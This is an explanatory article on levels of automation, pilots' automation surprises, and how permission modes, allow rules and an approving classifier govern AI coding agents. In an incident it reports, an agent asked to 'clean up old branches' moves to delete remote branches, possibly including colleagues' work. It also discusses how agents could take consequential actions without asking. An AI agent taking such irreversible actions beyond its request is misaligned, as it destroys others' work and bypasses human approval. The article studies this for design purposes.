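# Levels of automation, automation surprise, and when an AI agent should start actions under human oversight

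## What it means for a machine to take the initiative

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Some automated equipment acts only on command, while some also acts between commands. For example, an autopilot will level an aircraft off at an altitude that the pilot set ten minutes earlier. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked how this ability affects the person in charge. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. Each level on such a scale describes how a person and a machine divide the work of deciding, approving, acting and reporting.

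Later studies examined airliner cockpits and operating theatres. The same problem now occurs in everyday computer work, where people give tasks to AI agents, software that can edit files, run commands and send email with little or no further prompting.

Here, a machine takes the initiative when it starts an action without a person having told it to immediately beforehand. For example, someone sets a household thermostat to 19 degrees in October, and it turns on the boiler at four one morning in January. The thermostat needs no intentions to do this, and it is not disobeying anyone. A person did give it an instruction, but long before the action and without knowing exactly when or in what circumstances it would take effect.

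### Supervisory control

Most machines with initiative work under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while the machine carries out the actions. The best-studied case is the flight management system of an airliner. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how the pilot types in a sequence of targets that define a flight path, then engages one automatic mode for the vertical path and another for the lateral path. The computer then works through the targets in order without needing further input. Pilots can program it to fly from takeoff through landing.

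Pilots can also use less of the automation. When a controller near an airport asks for a quick change of course, the pilot can dial in a single heading or altitude and select a mode that captures and holds it. The stored route suits long, predictable stretches such as the cruise, while a dialled-in target suits a busy descent. The pilot now has to choose between them and keep track of what the system is doing by combining mode labels on one display, a route map on another and target values on a control panel.

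The drawback of this arrangement is that mistakes can take longer to show their effects. A pilot who pulls the control column the wrong way feels it at once. But Sarter and Woods point out that a wrong entry in a stored route may have no visible effect for a long time, and by then the pilot may have trouble tracing the effect back to the entry.

### Five jobs

When people argue about how much initiative a machine should have, they often conflate five separate jobs: choosing a goal, proposing an action, approving it, starting it, and reporting it. A machine can do some of these without doing the others.

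In a descent from cruising altitude, the pilots choose the goal when they enter the route, and they approve the descent when they engage the vertical mode. The computer calculates where the descent should begin, starts it there, and reports the change on the cockpit displays. The approval is still the pilots', even though they may have given it an hour earlier.

The system can also act to protect the aircraft, changing what it is doing to prevent or correct an unsafe configuration that a pilot's inputs would lead to. In this case, the designers set the goal when they built in the limit, and nobody on board approved the particular action.

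A machine can fail at reporting while doing the other four jobs well. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe an autopilot that silently compensates for uneven lift, such as from ice. The autopilot's goal is right and its action is sensible, but the crew may not learn of the trouble until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they have to take over late and unprepared. In a good human crew, the person flying would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting hard to hold. Poor reporting can therefore make a machine more dangerous than its record of correct actions suggests.

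### Modes and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how a system interprets inputs and what it does next. Caps Lock is a familiar example. Someone whose login fails because they typed their password with Caps Lock on has made a mode error, which is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The key has an indicator light, but O'Reilly's *Nonobvious Modes* notes that it is small and easy to overlook.

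A mode error requires both a device that responds differently to the same input depending on its setting and a person who has lost track of that setting. Woods and Sarter therefore treat mode errors as a breakdown between person and machine, rather than as either human error or machine failure.

Caps Lock changes only when the user presses it, but a flight management system can make an indirect mode change, one triggered by its own logic or sensors without a direct command. Suppose a pilot selects a fixed rate of climb that proves too steep, and the airspeed leaves its target range. The system switches to another mode, and the rate of climb may change sharply although nobody has touched the controls. A user who loses track of the mode on a simple device does no harm until the next keystroke. Sarter and Woods argue that when a device changes mode on its own, users can also err by doing nothing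 when they don't notice that they need to intervene. They therefore emphasize mode awareness, which is knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Knowing what it will do next is harder, because a label showing the current mode gives no direct warning of the next change.

An automation surprise occurs when a person finds that the automation has acted, or failed to act, contrary to expectation. The misunderstanding usually starts earlier, perhaps with a mistaken entry or an indirect mode change, and can go unnoticed until the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend. Woods and Sarter find the risk greatest when three conditions occur together: the system acts without immediately preceding directions, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing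 and will do. Because initiative is only one of these conditions, a machine could start many actions and still rarely surprise people, provided its users understand it and can see what it is doing.

### AI agents and their permissions

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. For questions of oversight, it is enough to define an AI agent as a system built on a language model, a program trained to produce text, that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as files, commands, browsers and email.

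Tools let a language model act; without them, it can only return text for a person to use or ignore. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's programming agent, gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might then run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read those, edit them, and run the tests again. The request names none of these six actions. The result of each step shapes the next, and a longer task can take dozens of steps. This is already a looser form of supervisory control than a pilot's, because the pilot enters the sequence of targets, while the agent's user states an outcome and the agent works out the sequence.

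Users have to guess how long that sequence will be. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go. Pilots would recognise this as a problem of mode awareness.

The main check on an agent is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks for approval of one specific action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a command that would run a project's tests and offers four answers. "Yes" approves the command once. The second answer also tells the agent not to ask again about commands of that form. The third approves the command and hands later approvals to another program. The fourth is "No". The first three answers all let the command run but differ greatly in what they permit afterwards.

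Choosing "don't ask again" for a command creates an allow rule, which lets an agent take a class of actions without asking. The rule's wording determines which actions it covers. In Claude Code, a rule for "git log" followed by an asterisk covers only commands that display a project's history, whereas "git" followed by an asterisk covers every command in the version-control program git, including those that overwrite work. Users can also write deny rules, which override allow rules. The program around the model enforces both kinds of rules. Instructions to the model influence what it attempts, but they do not change what the program permits.

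Permissions also differ in how long they last. A session is one continuous period of work between a person and an agent. A new session in Claude Code starts without the earlier conversation but keeps files of standing instructions and notes that the agent has saved for itself. Allow rules for commands also apply to every later session in the same project, but approval to edit files without asking ends with the session. A user may well remember giving approval but not whether it was for one session or for all later sessions in the project.

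A permission mode, which is a mode in the full human-factors sense, sits above the individual rules and determines what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic, the agent in manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores and proposes changes, and in most set-ups it cannot edit the source files until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges risky. Recent versions start ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode, so a user who changes no settings delegates most approvals by default.

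Set beside the flight management system, these modes differ mainly in who approves an action and what sets it going.

| Arrangement | Goal | Proposal | Approval | Start | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight system on a stored route | Pilot | Pilot, by entering the route | Pilot, in advance | Computer | Cockpit displays |
| Flight system protecting the aircraft | Designers | None | None on board | Computer | Cockpit displays |
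| Agent in manual mode | User | Agent, one action at a time | User, each time | User's "yes" | Agent |
| Agent with an allow rule | User | None for the single action | User, in advance, for a whole class | Agent | Agent |
| Agent in plan mode | User | Agent, as a whole plan | User, for the plan | Agent, under the mode the user picks on approval | Agent |
| Agent in auto mode | User | Agent, to the classifier | Classifier, for most actions | Agent | Agent |

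In manual mode, the agent carries out the command but does not take the initiative, because the user instructs it to act by saying "yes" immediately beforehand. Under an allow rule, the agent takes the initiative, although the user has approved the action in general terms.

Permission modes introduce mode errors. In Claude Code, pressing Shift and Tab together normally switches to the next permission mode. When a finished plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it and the agent starts editing, so a user who only wanted to leave plan mode can authorise the work by mistake. The problem was worse in an earlier version. According to Anthropic, a user who pressed those keys while typing a comment on a proposed file edit approved that action for the rest of the session, and the program discarded the comment.

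Some agents start work without waiting for a user. Anthropic defines a channel as a connection that pushes outside events, such as incoming chat messages, into a running session so the agent can react while its user is away.

### The question and the evidence

Whether an agent should start an action, propose it and wait, or leave it to the person depends more on the action than on the agent. The same agent may read a file, delete a folder and change a live database in one afternoon. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can reverse the edit, but its snapshots don't cover changes to a remote database. It would be odd to treat the two kinds of change the same way. Asking before every action also has a drawback, because each prompt takes some of the person's limited attention.

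Six kinds of evidence bear on this, each with different strengths. Scales and theory, such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, lay out the options but cannot predict what a busy operator will do with them. Simulator studies can show how a misunderstanding arises, but their samples are small and nobody is in danger. Sarter and Woods, for example, had twenty airline pilots fly a scenario full of events chosen to test their understanding of the automation, and questioned them during the quiet phases and afterwards. Accidents show the harm that the same misunderstandings can cause, though Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who know the ending find the missed clues obvious. Laboratory experiments isolate a single cause. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, had 24 people edit text and found fewer mode errors when they held down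 a foot pedal to stay in typing mode than when they switched modes from the keyboard. The result is clear, but editing text is quite different from flying a plane. Usage data from AI companies cover real work on a scale no simulator can match, but a count of approvals does not show whether anyone read the prompts. That is one reason to run experiments such as the one with 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Incident reports establish that a failure can happen and often how it unfolded. They are a poor guide to how often it happens because, as Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial operators, people report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from.

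## The scales of automation and what they leave out

Sheridan and Verplank devised their scale when nobody could build a robot that could work on the seabed by itself. An engineer could still give a computer part of the work, and the scale lists ten ways to do so. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the original as a three-page table, with one column for what the person does, another for what the computer does, and arrows showing which step triggers which. Later authors usually reprint a ten-line list of only the computer's side. The version they quote most comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

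### Ten levels in two versions

The two versions differ more than their shared numbering suggests. The 1978 column below mostly follows the fuller wording in *Automation*, an entry in Designing Buildings, an online encyclopedia for the construction industry.

| Level | 1978 table | 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
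| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The computer lays out all the options |
| 3 | The computer helps to work out the options and recommends one, which the person may ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action and the person decides whether to do it | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
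| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the job, then tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | The computer does the job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
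| 9 | The computer does the job when told to, and decides whether to report | The computer acts and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

Level 1 of the 1978 scale included a computer. An operator on a ship can only move an underwater arm through a machine, so even at the most manual level, the machine carried out the person's decision. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study of software that extracts information from text, and PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, both describe level 1 this way. The 2000 list removes the computer from level 1.

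The change at level 6 matters more. Giving an operator three seconds to object satisfies the 2000 wording but probably not the 1978 wording, which requires plenty of time. The stricter condition was already missing from a short list that Sheridan published in 1992, which gives the person only "a restricted time to veto" (reprinted in Inagaki (2003), *Adaptive Automation*).

The 2000 list says that a level 10 computer ignores people, but it omits a distinction that bears directly on initiative. In the fuller wording, only a level 10 computer decides whether the job should be done at all. At every lower level, someone has already requested the job, and the levels differ in how the computer goes about it. Johnson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the original table. In that table, only the person can request options and only the computer can tell the other party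 what it did, which implies that the person starts the activity and then monitors it.

A machine can therefore take the initiative on particular actions without ever choosing its own job, and most AI agents are in this position.

### Where initiative changes hands

Initiative passes from person to machine between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the machine acts only if the person approves, which is called management by consent. At level 6, it gives the person a chance to veto the action and goes ahead if they don't, which is called management by exception. The weakness of management by exception is that silence can mean agreement, distraction or absence. Whether people also check more carefully under one arrangement than the other is a question for experiment.

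At level 7 the person loses the veto, learns of the action only afterwards, and can only repair the damage or prevent a repetition. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out, so the scale makes its finest distinctions about reporting where a report comes too late to prevent the action. Those distinctions still matter, as with the autopilot that silently compensates for ice on the wings, which belongs at level 8 or 9.

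*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software in which a person and a program explore data together. It found only five of the ten levels in use, the highest being to act and then inform the person. One reviewed system, which sorts documents into topics, proposes merging or splitting sets of documents and gives the user limited time to accept or decline. The time limit resembles level 6, but the system makes the change only when the user clicks to accept, so the user keeps the initiative.

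### One request at six levels

An incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows what these differences mean for an AI agent. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a branch is a separate line of work on a project. Local branches are on the user's computer, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

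An agent could handle the same request at any level from 3 to 8, as worded in the 2000 list. Suppose the agent's pattern matches twelve remote branches, one of which holds a colleague's unfinished work.

At level 3, the agent offers a shortlist: delete the finished local branches, delete the twelve remote ones as well, or just list the candidates. The options show the user that "old branches" could mean several things. There is nothing to stop yet, because nothing happens until the user picks an option and runs the command.

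At level 4, the agent recommends deleting the remote branches and leaves the user to do it. The user can still decline by doing nothing, but the screen no longer shows the alternatives, which were the most obvious hint that the agent may have misunderstood the request.

Level 5 is the ordinary permission prompt. The user sees the command and can refuse it; if the user is away, the branches are left unchanged. The protection depends on what the prompt shows. If the command uses a pattern instead of naming the twelve branches, the user could read the whole command and still unknowingly approve the loss of a colleague's work.

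At level 6, the agent shows the same command with a notice that it will run in thirty seconds. A user at the keyboard can cancel it but has little time to find out who owns the branches, and a user who has stepped away cannot cancel it. An agent that followed the 1978 wording would have to wait long enough for the user to check properly, which might mean waiting until the colleague replied to a message.

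At level 7, the agent deletes the branches and then lists them. The user can't stop the deletion, but can warn the colleague, who may still have a copy to upload again. At level 8, the agent lists them only if the user asks. A user who was thinking of local branches has no reason to ask, and may first hear of the deletion when the colleague complains.

In all six cases the agent misreads the request before any question of approval comes up. The level determines how many chances the user gets to notice the mistake, but Sheridan and Verplank's table has no step for settling what the request meant. Anthropic tries to address the misreading itself by telling auto mode's classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

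The classifier does not fit the table either. The scale has two parties, a person and a computer, but in auto mode one computer approves what another proposes. An action that the classifier allows looks like level 7 or 8 to the user, but like level 5 from the agent's side, because the agent had to obtain approval.

### Four stages and how to choose a level for each

The agent in the example did several kinds of work before it tried to delete anything, and a single number does not show this. Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a machine may gather information on its own but have no power to act on it.

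Inagaki illustrates the stages mostly from aviation. To acquire information, a machine may only collect and display data, as a radar does, or it may also filter them. For example, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet, so as not to distract the pilots at a critical moment. The bell's designers have decided what the crew will know and when, even though nobody would call the bell an autonomous machine.

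Analysis covers predictions and summaries, such as a laptop's estimate of its remaining battery life or the arc on a cockpit display that marks where a descent will begin. The familiar levels apply again to selecting an action or a diagnosis. Inagaki places an expert system that offers several possible diagnoses at level 2 or 3, and one that shows only the most likely diagnosis at level 4.

The collision-avoidance system on airliners shows how much the level of automation can differ between stages. The first two stages are almost fully automatic, while the pilots carry out the last. The system detects a conflict with another aircraft, works out an escape and announces it, for example as an instruction to climb. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong. Inagaki puts the system at level 4 because it cannot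 move the controls.

The designer of the branch-cleaning agent could use the same separation. The agent could list every branch and look up its owner and last change without asking, since reading does no harm. It could then propose which branches to delete, and wait for approval before deleting any that other people share. If one level of automation applied to the whole request, the agent would either have to ask before reading anything or be free to delete shared work without asking.

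Parasuraman and colleagues propose that the designer pick a provisional level for a stage and evaluate it first by its effects on the operator. These primary criteria are the operator's workload, understanding of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too much, and ability to do the job by hand. The designer then considers secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and revises the level if necessary.

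The criteria list what a designer should examine, but they include no rule for weighing one against another. A high level of automation might reduce workload and also erode skill, and the designer has to judge which matters more in that job. The word "secondary" is also slightly misleading, because it refers to a criterion's place in the order of evaluation, not its importance. In a case like the deleted branches, the potential harm from a wrong action could determine the choice of level almost by itself. Experiments that compare levels at different stages provide some of the measurements the criteria lack, mostly of effects on people.

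### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

On this definition, autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which an agent's tools can widen or restrict. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. This distinction is useful because people often call agents "more autonomous" when they mean that the agents have been given more tools.

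Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same tools, handles the same request under each of the five roles. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The last column of the table matches the roles to Sheridan and Verplank's levels only roughly, because the levels describe a single step while the roles describe a working relationship over a whole task.

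| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Nearest older levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code as the user works | Keeps the plan and decides when the agent acts | 2 to 5 |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share while the user does the rest | Edits the plan and the results, and takes over at any time | Varies with who has which task |
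| Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and knowledge | Comments, pauses the work and asks for changes | 5 when it consults, 7 in between |
| Approver | Makes most decisions and stops when blocked or before consequential actions | Approves, refuses and supplies passwords | 5 for the chosen actions, 7 or 8 for the rest |
| Observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off | 8, with an off-switch |

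The roles show whether the user can step in and do the work, which the older scale does not. A collaborator can take over from the agent in the middle of a task, while a consultant may have to send a message and wait for the agent to change its own work. The collaborator has far more control, even when both agents are at level 7 for a given step.

The approver relies on the agent to recognise consequential actions and stop before taking them, but Feng and colleagues leave open how it can do this reliably. An agent that mistakes twelve neglected branches for rubbish will delete them without asking for approval. Users can reduce the risk by listing beforehand the actions that need approval, but the list will cover only the dangers they think of.

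Even the observer's agent falls short of level 10 in the 1978 sense because, although it plans everything and the user cannot redirect it, it is still working on a request. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes that request, which could be another AI agent. A person might ask one agent to tidy a project, and that agent might ask another to deal with the branches. The first agent would then approve the deletion, and the person could be an observer without having chosen the role.

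Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or surroundings. To find the level, evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reached the required score, it would count as level 5, where the user only observes. If not, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeded.

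This test partly conflicts with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. It would identify an agent built to wait for approval, because that agent would stall. But among agents that can continue alone, the score would depend largely on how good they are at the task. The test could also miss an agent's most important failure. An agent that deletes the wrong branches without asking needs no help, so it would pass unless the scoring counted the loss.

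### The dispute over levels

Critics have objected to almost every part of the older scale, beginning with the idea that autonomy can be placed on a single scale. Johnson and colleagues point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient, while the Mars rover lacked self-directedness because engineers on Earth controlled it tightly. A machine in the middle of the scale may be able to do the entire task by itself but act only on a person's direction, so "semi-autonomous" would misdescribe both its self-sufficiency and its self-directedness.

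The order of the levels is doubtful too. Gathering options ranks below selecting one, but it may give more control over the outcome if the person has no other way of knowing what the options are. The branch-cleaning agent could stay at level 3 and still decide the outcome by leaving the local clean-up off its shortlist.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it suggests that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designers to aim for a high degree of both. A tool that deleted twelve branches at one click, showed exactly what it had deleted and restored them at another click would come close to this, but it would not fit well at any single point on the scale.

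The scales also leave out the size of the task. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles. The cars were fully autonomous on the competition's course, but might have been far from autonomous on a trip to buy groceries.

The scale's defenders can reasonably reply that the original table's title confined it to decisions about "a single elemental decisive step". A level applies to one function at one moment, not to a whole machine. Inagaki's account of an airliner fits this reading. Pilots usually handle both the lateral and the vertical path during takeoff, often give both to the automation in the cruise, and may take one back in the descent, so it would make little sense to assign the whole aircraft one level. Sheridan later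 remarked, as Johnson and colleagues report, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

The reply keeps the scale usable by applying it to each step rather than to the whole agent. An agent that takes sixty steps can then have up to sixty levels, and someone still has to decide where each step ends. For example, an agent can delete twelve branches with one command, which could involve twelve separate decisions for the branches' owners.

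The deepest disagreement is about coordination. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that dividing tasks between people and machines cannot produce good cooperation, because automation changes the person's work as well as removing some of it. They want designers to ask how people and machines can get along. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and recommended that the Department of Defense stop using them. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, also argues that the scale mainly covers who has authority and offers much less on collaboration. She adds that engineers have made little progress in balancing roles between people and computers, although they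 recognised the problem more than sixty years earlier.

Parasuraman and colleagues had accepted the premise of this criticism, writing in the abstract of their 2000 paper that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination. Sheridan and Verplank also expected better computers to increase the need for good interaction with people. The two sides disagree about whether a scale of who does what helps a designer foresee those changes.

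Johnson and colleagues try to show that it does not. They take a version of level 6 and list what the person and the computer need from each other at every step. Before approving an action, the person needs the reasons for it and some idea of the computer's confidence. While it runs, the person needs to know its status and progress. The computer needs the person's preferences and any limits on what it may do. The level's description includes none of this. The original table also omits a stop function, although the person must have one at level 6.

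They then change the design so that the computer goes straight from gathering options to selecting one, without waiting for the person to ask. Their analysis shows that this makes the machine more autonomous, but also that the person has less say over when the computer chooses and no longer sees the options. A designer who looked only at the level would see the increase in autonomy but miss both losses. Two agents at the same level can also differ in what they show the user. Suppose both ask before deleting branches, which puts them at level 5. One shows only the command, while the other adds that the branches are on a shared server and that a colleague changed one last week. Only the second gives the user a fair chance of refusing for the right reason.

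Kaber (2018) questioned how well models of levels of automation predict what operators do, and Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed in their reply. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face instead of constrained, artificial situations. Models built on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems, which would explain why predictions often differ from real-life observations.

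This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict from a level how well a person will supervise. It is less of a problem for using the levels as a vocabulary, which is roughly the use Johnson and colleagues leave for them when they call them a labelling mechanism. A designer who wants to know how a level will work in practice still has to build the system, try it and compare it with another. But any scheme needs a way to distinguish a system that acts only if a person approves from one that acts unless a person objects. Johnson and colleagues' own analysis keeps a separate row for approving an action, between selecting it and starting it.

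## Studies of pilots surprised by their automation

A level of automation describes who starts an action, but not whether the other party will notice it. In 1986 and 1987, Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for NASA. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20 per cent agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand.

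Ratings like these show that something is wrong but don't identify the problem. Sarter and Woods, both at Ohio State University at the time, collected pilots' accounts of particular surprises and then staged similar events in a simulator.

### What pilots reported and what trainees did

In the first study, published in 1992, they asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline whether they agreed with Wiener's two statements, and to describe in detail every surprise they could recall. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that they did not understand all of it. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more willing to reply, so the percentages are less useful than the descriptions.

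The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer flies the climbs and descents of a stored route. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always tell what it would do next. In nine, the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started its descent.

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the displayed start of the descent, the aircraft did not descend. By the time they had worked out why, they were past that point and their airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent, and the computer, which followed its stored instructions throughout, put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path.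 The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

Another 54 reports were about data entry. The airline was using three versions of the software at once, and they required different formats for the same altitude restriction. A pilot who used the wrong format saw the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help the pilot find the right one. Some of these failed entries contributed to aircraft violating their assigned altitudes. A further 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

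Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions. In the early sessions, the trainees had trouble finding the right page or format. By the last sessions they could mostly do this, and their remaining errors came from not understanding how the parts of the system worked together. Experienced pilots had reported the same difficulties in the survey. Trainees could often describe what the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, does during a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge.

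### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

A pilot can fly for years without discovering such a gap, because ordinary flights rarely expose one. For the second study, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods designed a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had already collected. Fourteen of the twenty pilots had flown the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each pilot flew with an instructor, who acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did.

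Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. But more than fourteen had trouble with each of seven other tasks, most of which involved unusual events or predicting what the automation would do.

Just before take-off, the instructor asked each pilot how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The right answer depends on how the autothrottle behaves as the aircraft gathers speed:

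1. The pilot moves the throttle levers part of the way forward and presses a button that hands them to the autothrottle.
2. The autothrottle pushes the levers to take-off thrust and keeps that setting as its target.
3. Below 64 knots it goes on pursuing the target, so if the pilot pulls the levers back, it pushes them forward again.
4. At 64 knots the display changes to "THR HOLD". The autothrottle stops moving the levers, and the pilot can now set them by hand.

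A pilot who abandons take-off at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines will return to take-off thrust while the pilot is braking. Sixteen of the twenty pilots described pulling the levers back, reversing the engines and braking, but not disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked them about it directly, three realised they had missed a step, and two were unsure but said they would hold the levers back by hand. The other four pilots had included the step at once, though one of them thought it was merely standard procedure. Sarter and Woods concluded that thirteen pilots did not understand how the autothrottle controls thrust during take-off, while three had the knowledge but did not apply it.

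No pilot actually abandoned a take-off, so the answers show what the pilots expected the autothrottle to do, but not how they would have reacted once the levers began to move. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the movement would be ready to resist it. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

The results were similar for go-around mode, which helps a pilot break off a landing and climb away. It becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet above the ground with the autothrottle armed. Five pilots knew this. Eight knew that it depended on altitude but could not give the figure, four had no idea, and three thought it became available when the aircraft picked up the glide slope, the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway.

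The researchers also asked the pilots how to get out of the automatic approach mode once it was following the beam. Seven pilots knew no method, and another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not, such as pressing the approach button again. If a controller had ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, these pilots could have lost time on failed attempts.

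Later in the flight, the glide slope signal failed at about 3,000 feet. The instrument showed this only by removing a pointer and the guidance bars, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the instrument. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a fault.

Some pilots were surprised when the automation did nothing. Eleven times, a pilot entered a new target but did not engage a mode to pursue it. Trainees did this nine of those times. Sarter and Woods think the pilots were treating the system like a colleague, who would know to fly to a new altitude without a second instruction.

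The experienced pilots delegated more to the automation when they had more time. When they had to join a new course soon after take-off, thirteen of the fourteen dialled in a target instead of reprogramming the route. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, which gave them longer to act, eleven reprogrammed the computer. Five of the six trainees did the opposite in each case. Dialled-in modes were easier to manage when the pilot was busy because they mostly respond to direct commands and do not start a sequence of their own.

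After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." If that is common, questionnaires will understate the problem, because pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they have not noticed.

The study has limits that a larger sample alone would not fix. Sarter and Woods chose events that earlier pilots had found difficult, so the sixteen failures out of twenty can't be used to estimate how often pilots go wrong on an ordinary flight. The instructor did not help, whereas a real second pilot might have caught some of the mistakes. The questions could also have changed the result, since asking pilots which mode comes next prompts them to think about it. Sarter and Woods raise a similar objection to freezing a simulator to quiz the pilot. The study does show that a pilot with a thousand hours of experience who handles routine work well can still be wrong about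 which actions the machine will start.

### Mode changes that nobody commands

In a third paper, from 1995, Sarter and Woods argued that the usual idea of a mode error, which came from devices such as word processors, was too narrow for machines whose modes can change indirectly, for example just because an aircraft has reached a target altitude.

An unexpected mode change can also follow from a command that the pilot gave for another purpose. In the Airbus A320's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle and the aircraft ignores any altitude limits in the stored route. A pilot can enter this mode deliberately by selecting a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude and already levelling off, selecting a lower altitude starts the mode even if the pilot does not pull the knob. A pilot who does not realize the aircraft is that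 close to the target has no reason to expect the change. This contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990.

An automation surprise may start with an event the pilots did not cause. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a 737 captain whose aircraft hit another aircraft's wake while turning onto an assigned heading. The automation dropped out of the mode that was steering towards that heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before a controller corrected them.

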